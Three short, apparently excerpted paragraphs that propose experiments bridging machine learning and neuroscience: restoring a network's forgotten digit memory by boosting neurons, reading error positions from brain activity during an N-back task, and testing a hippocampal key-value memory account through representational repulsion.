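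A fairer version of the silent-memory experiment would copy the mouse studies more closely. Researchers would note which neurons were most active while a network learned digits. After the network had learned clothes and forgotten the digits, they would boost those neurons without changing any weights or using a saved copy. If the network then recovered the digits, this would show that the finished network still contained the memory. Boosting random neurons, or neurons noted during a third task, should not have the same effect.

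Researchers could test whether the N-back results extend to people by recording brain activity during the task and trying to read from it where the matching letter had been, including on trials the person answered wrongly. If the correct position were readable on most errors, people and models would share more than a pattern of mistakes, but if it were missing, they would be making the same mistakes for different reasons.

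The obvious way to test the key-value account is with an experiment on repulsion. After an animal has learned two overlapping routes and its hippocampus represents the shared stretch differently for each, researchers could remove any need to tell the routes apart. If the account is right, the keys should then become more similar again while the memories in the cortex stay the same. If keys and memories always changed together, there would be less reason to think that the brain stores them separately.
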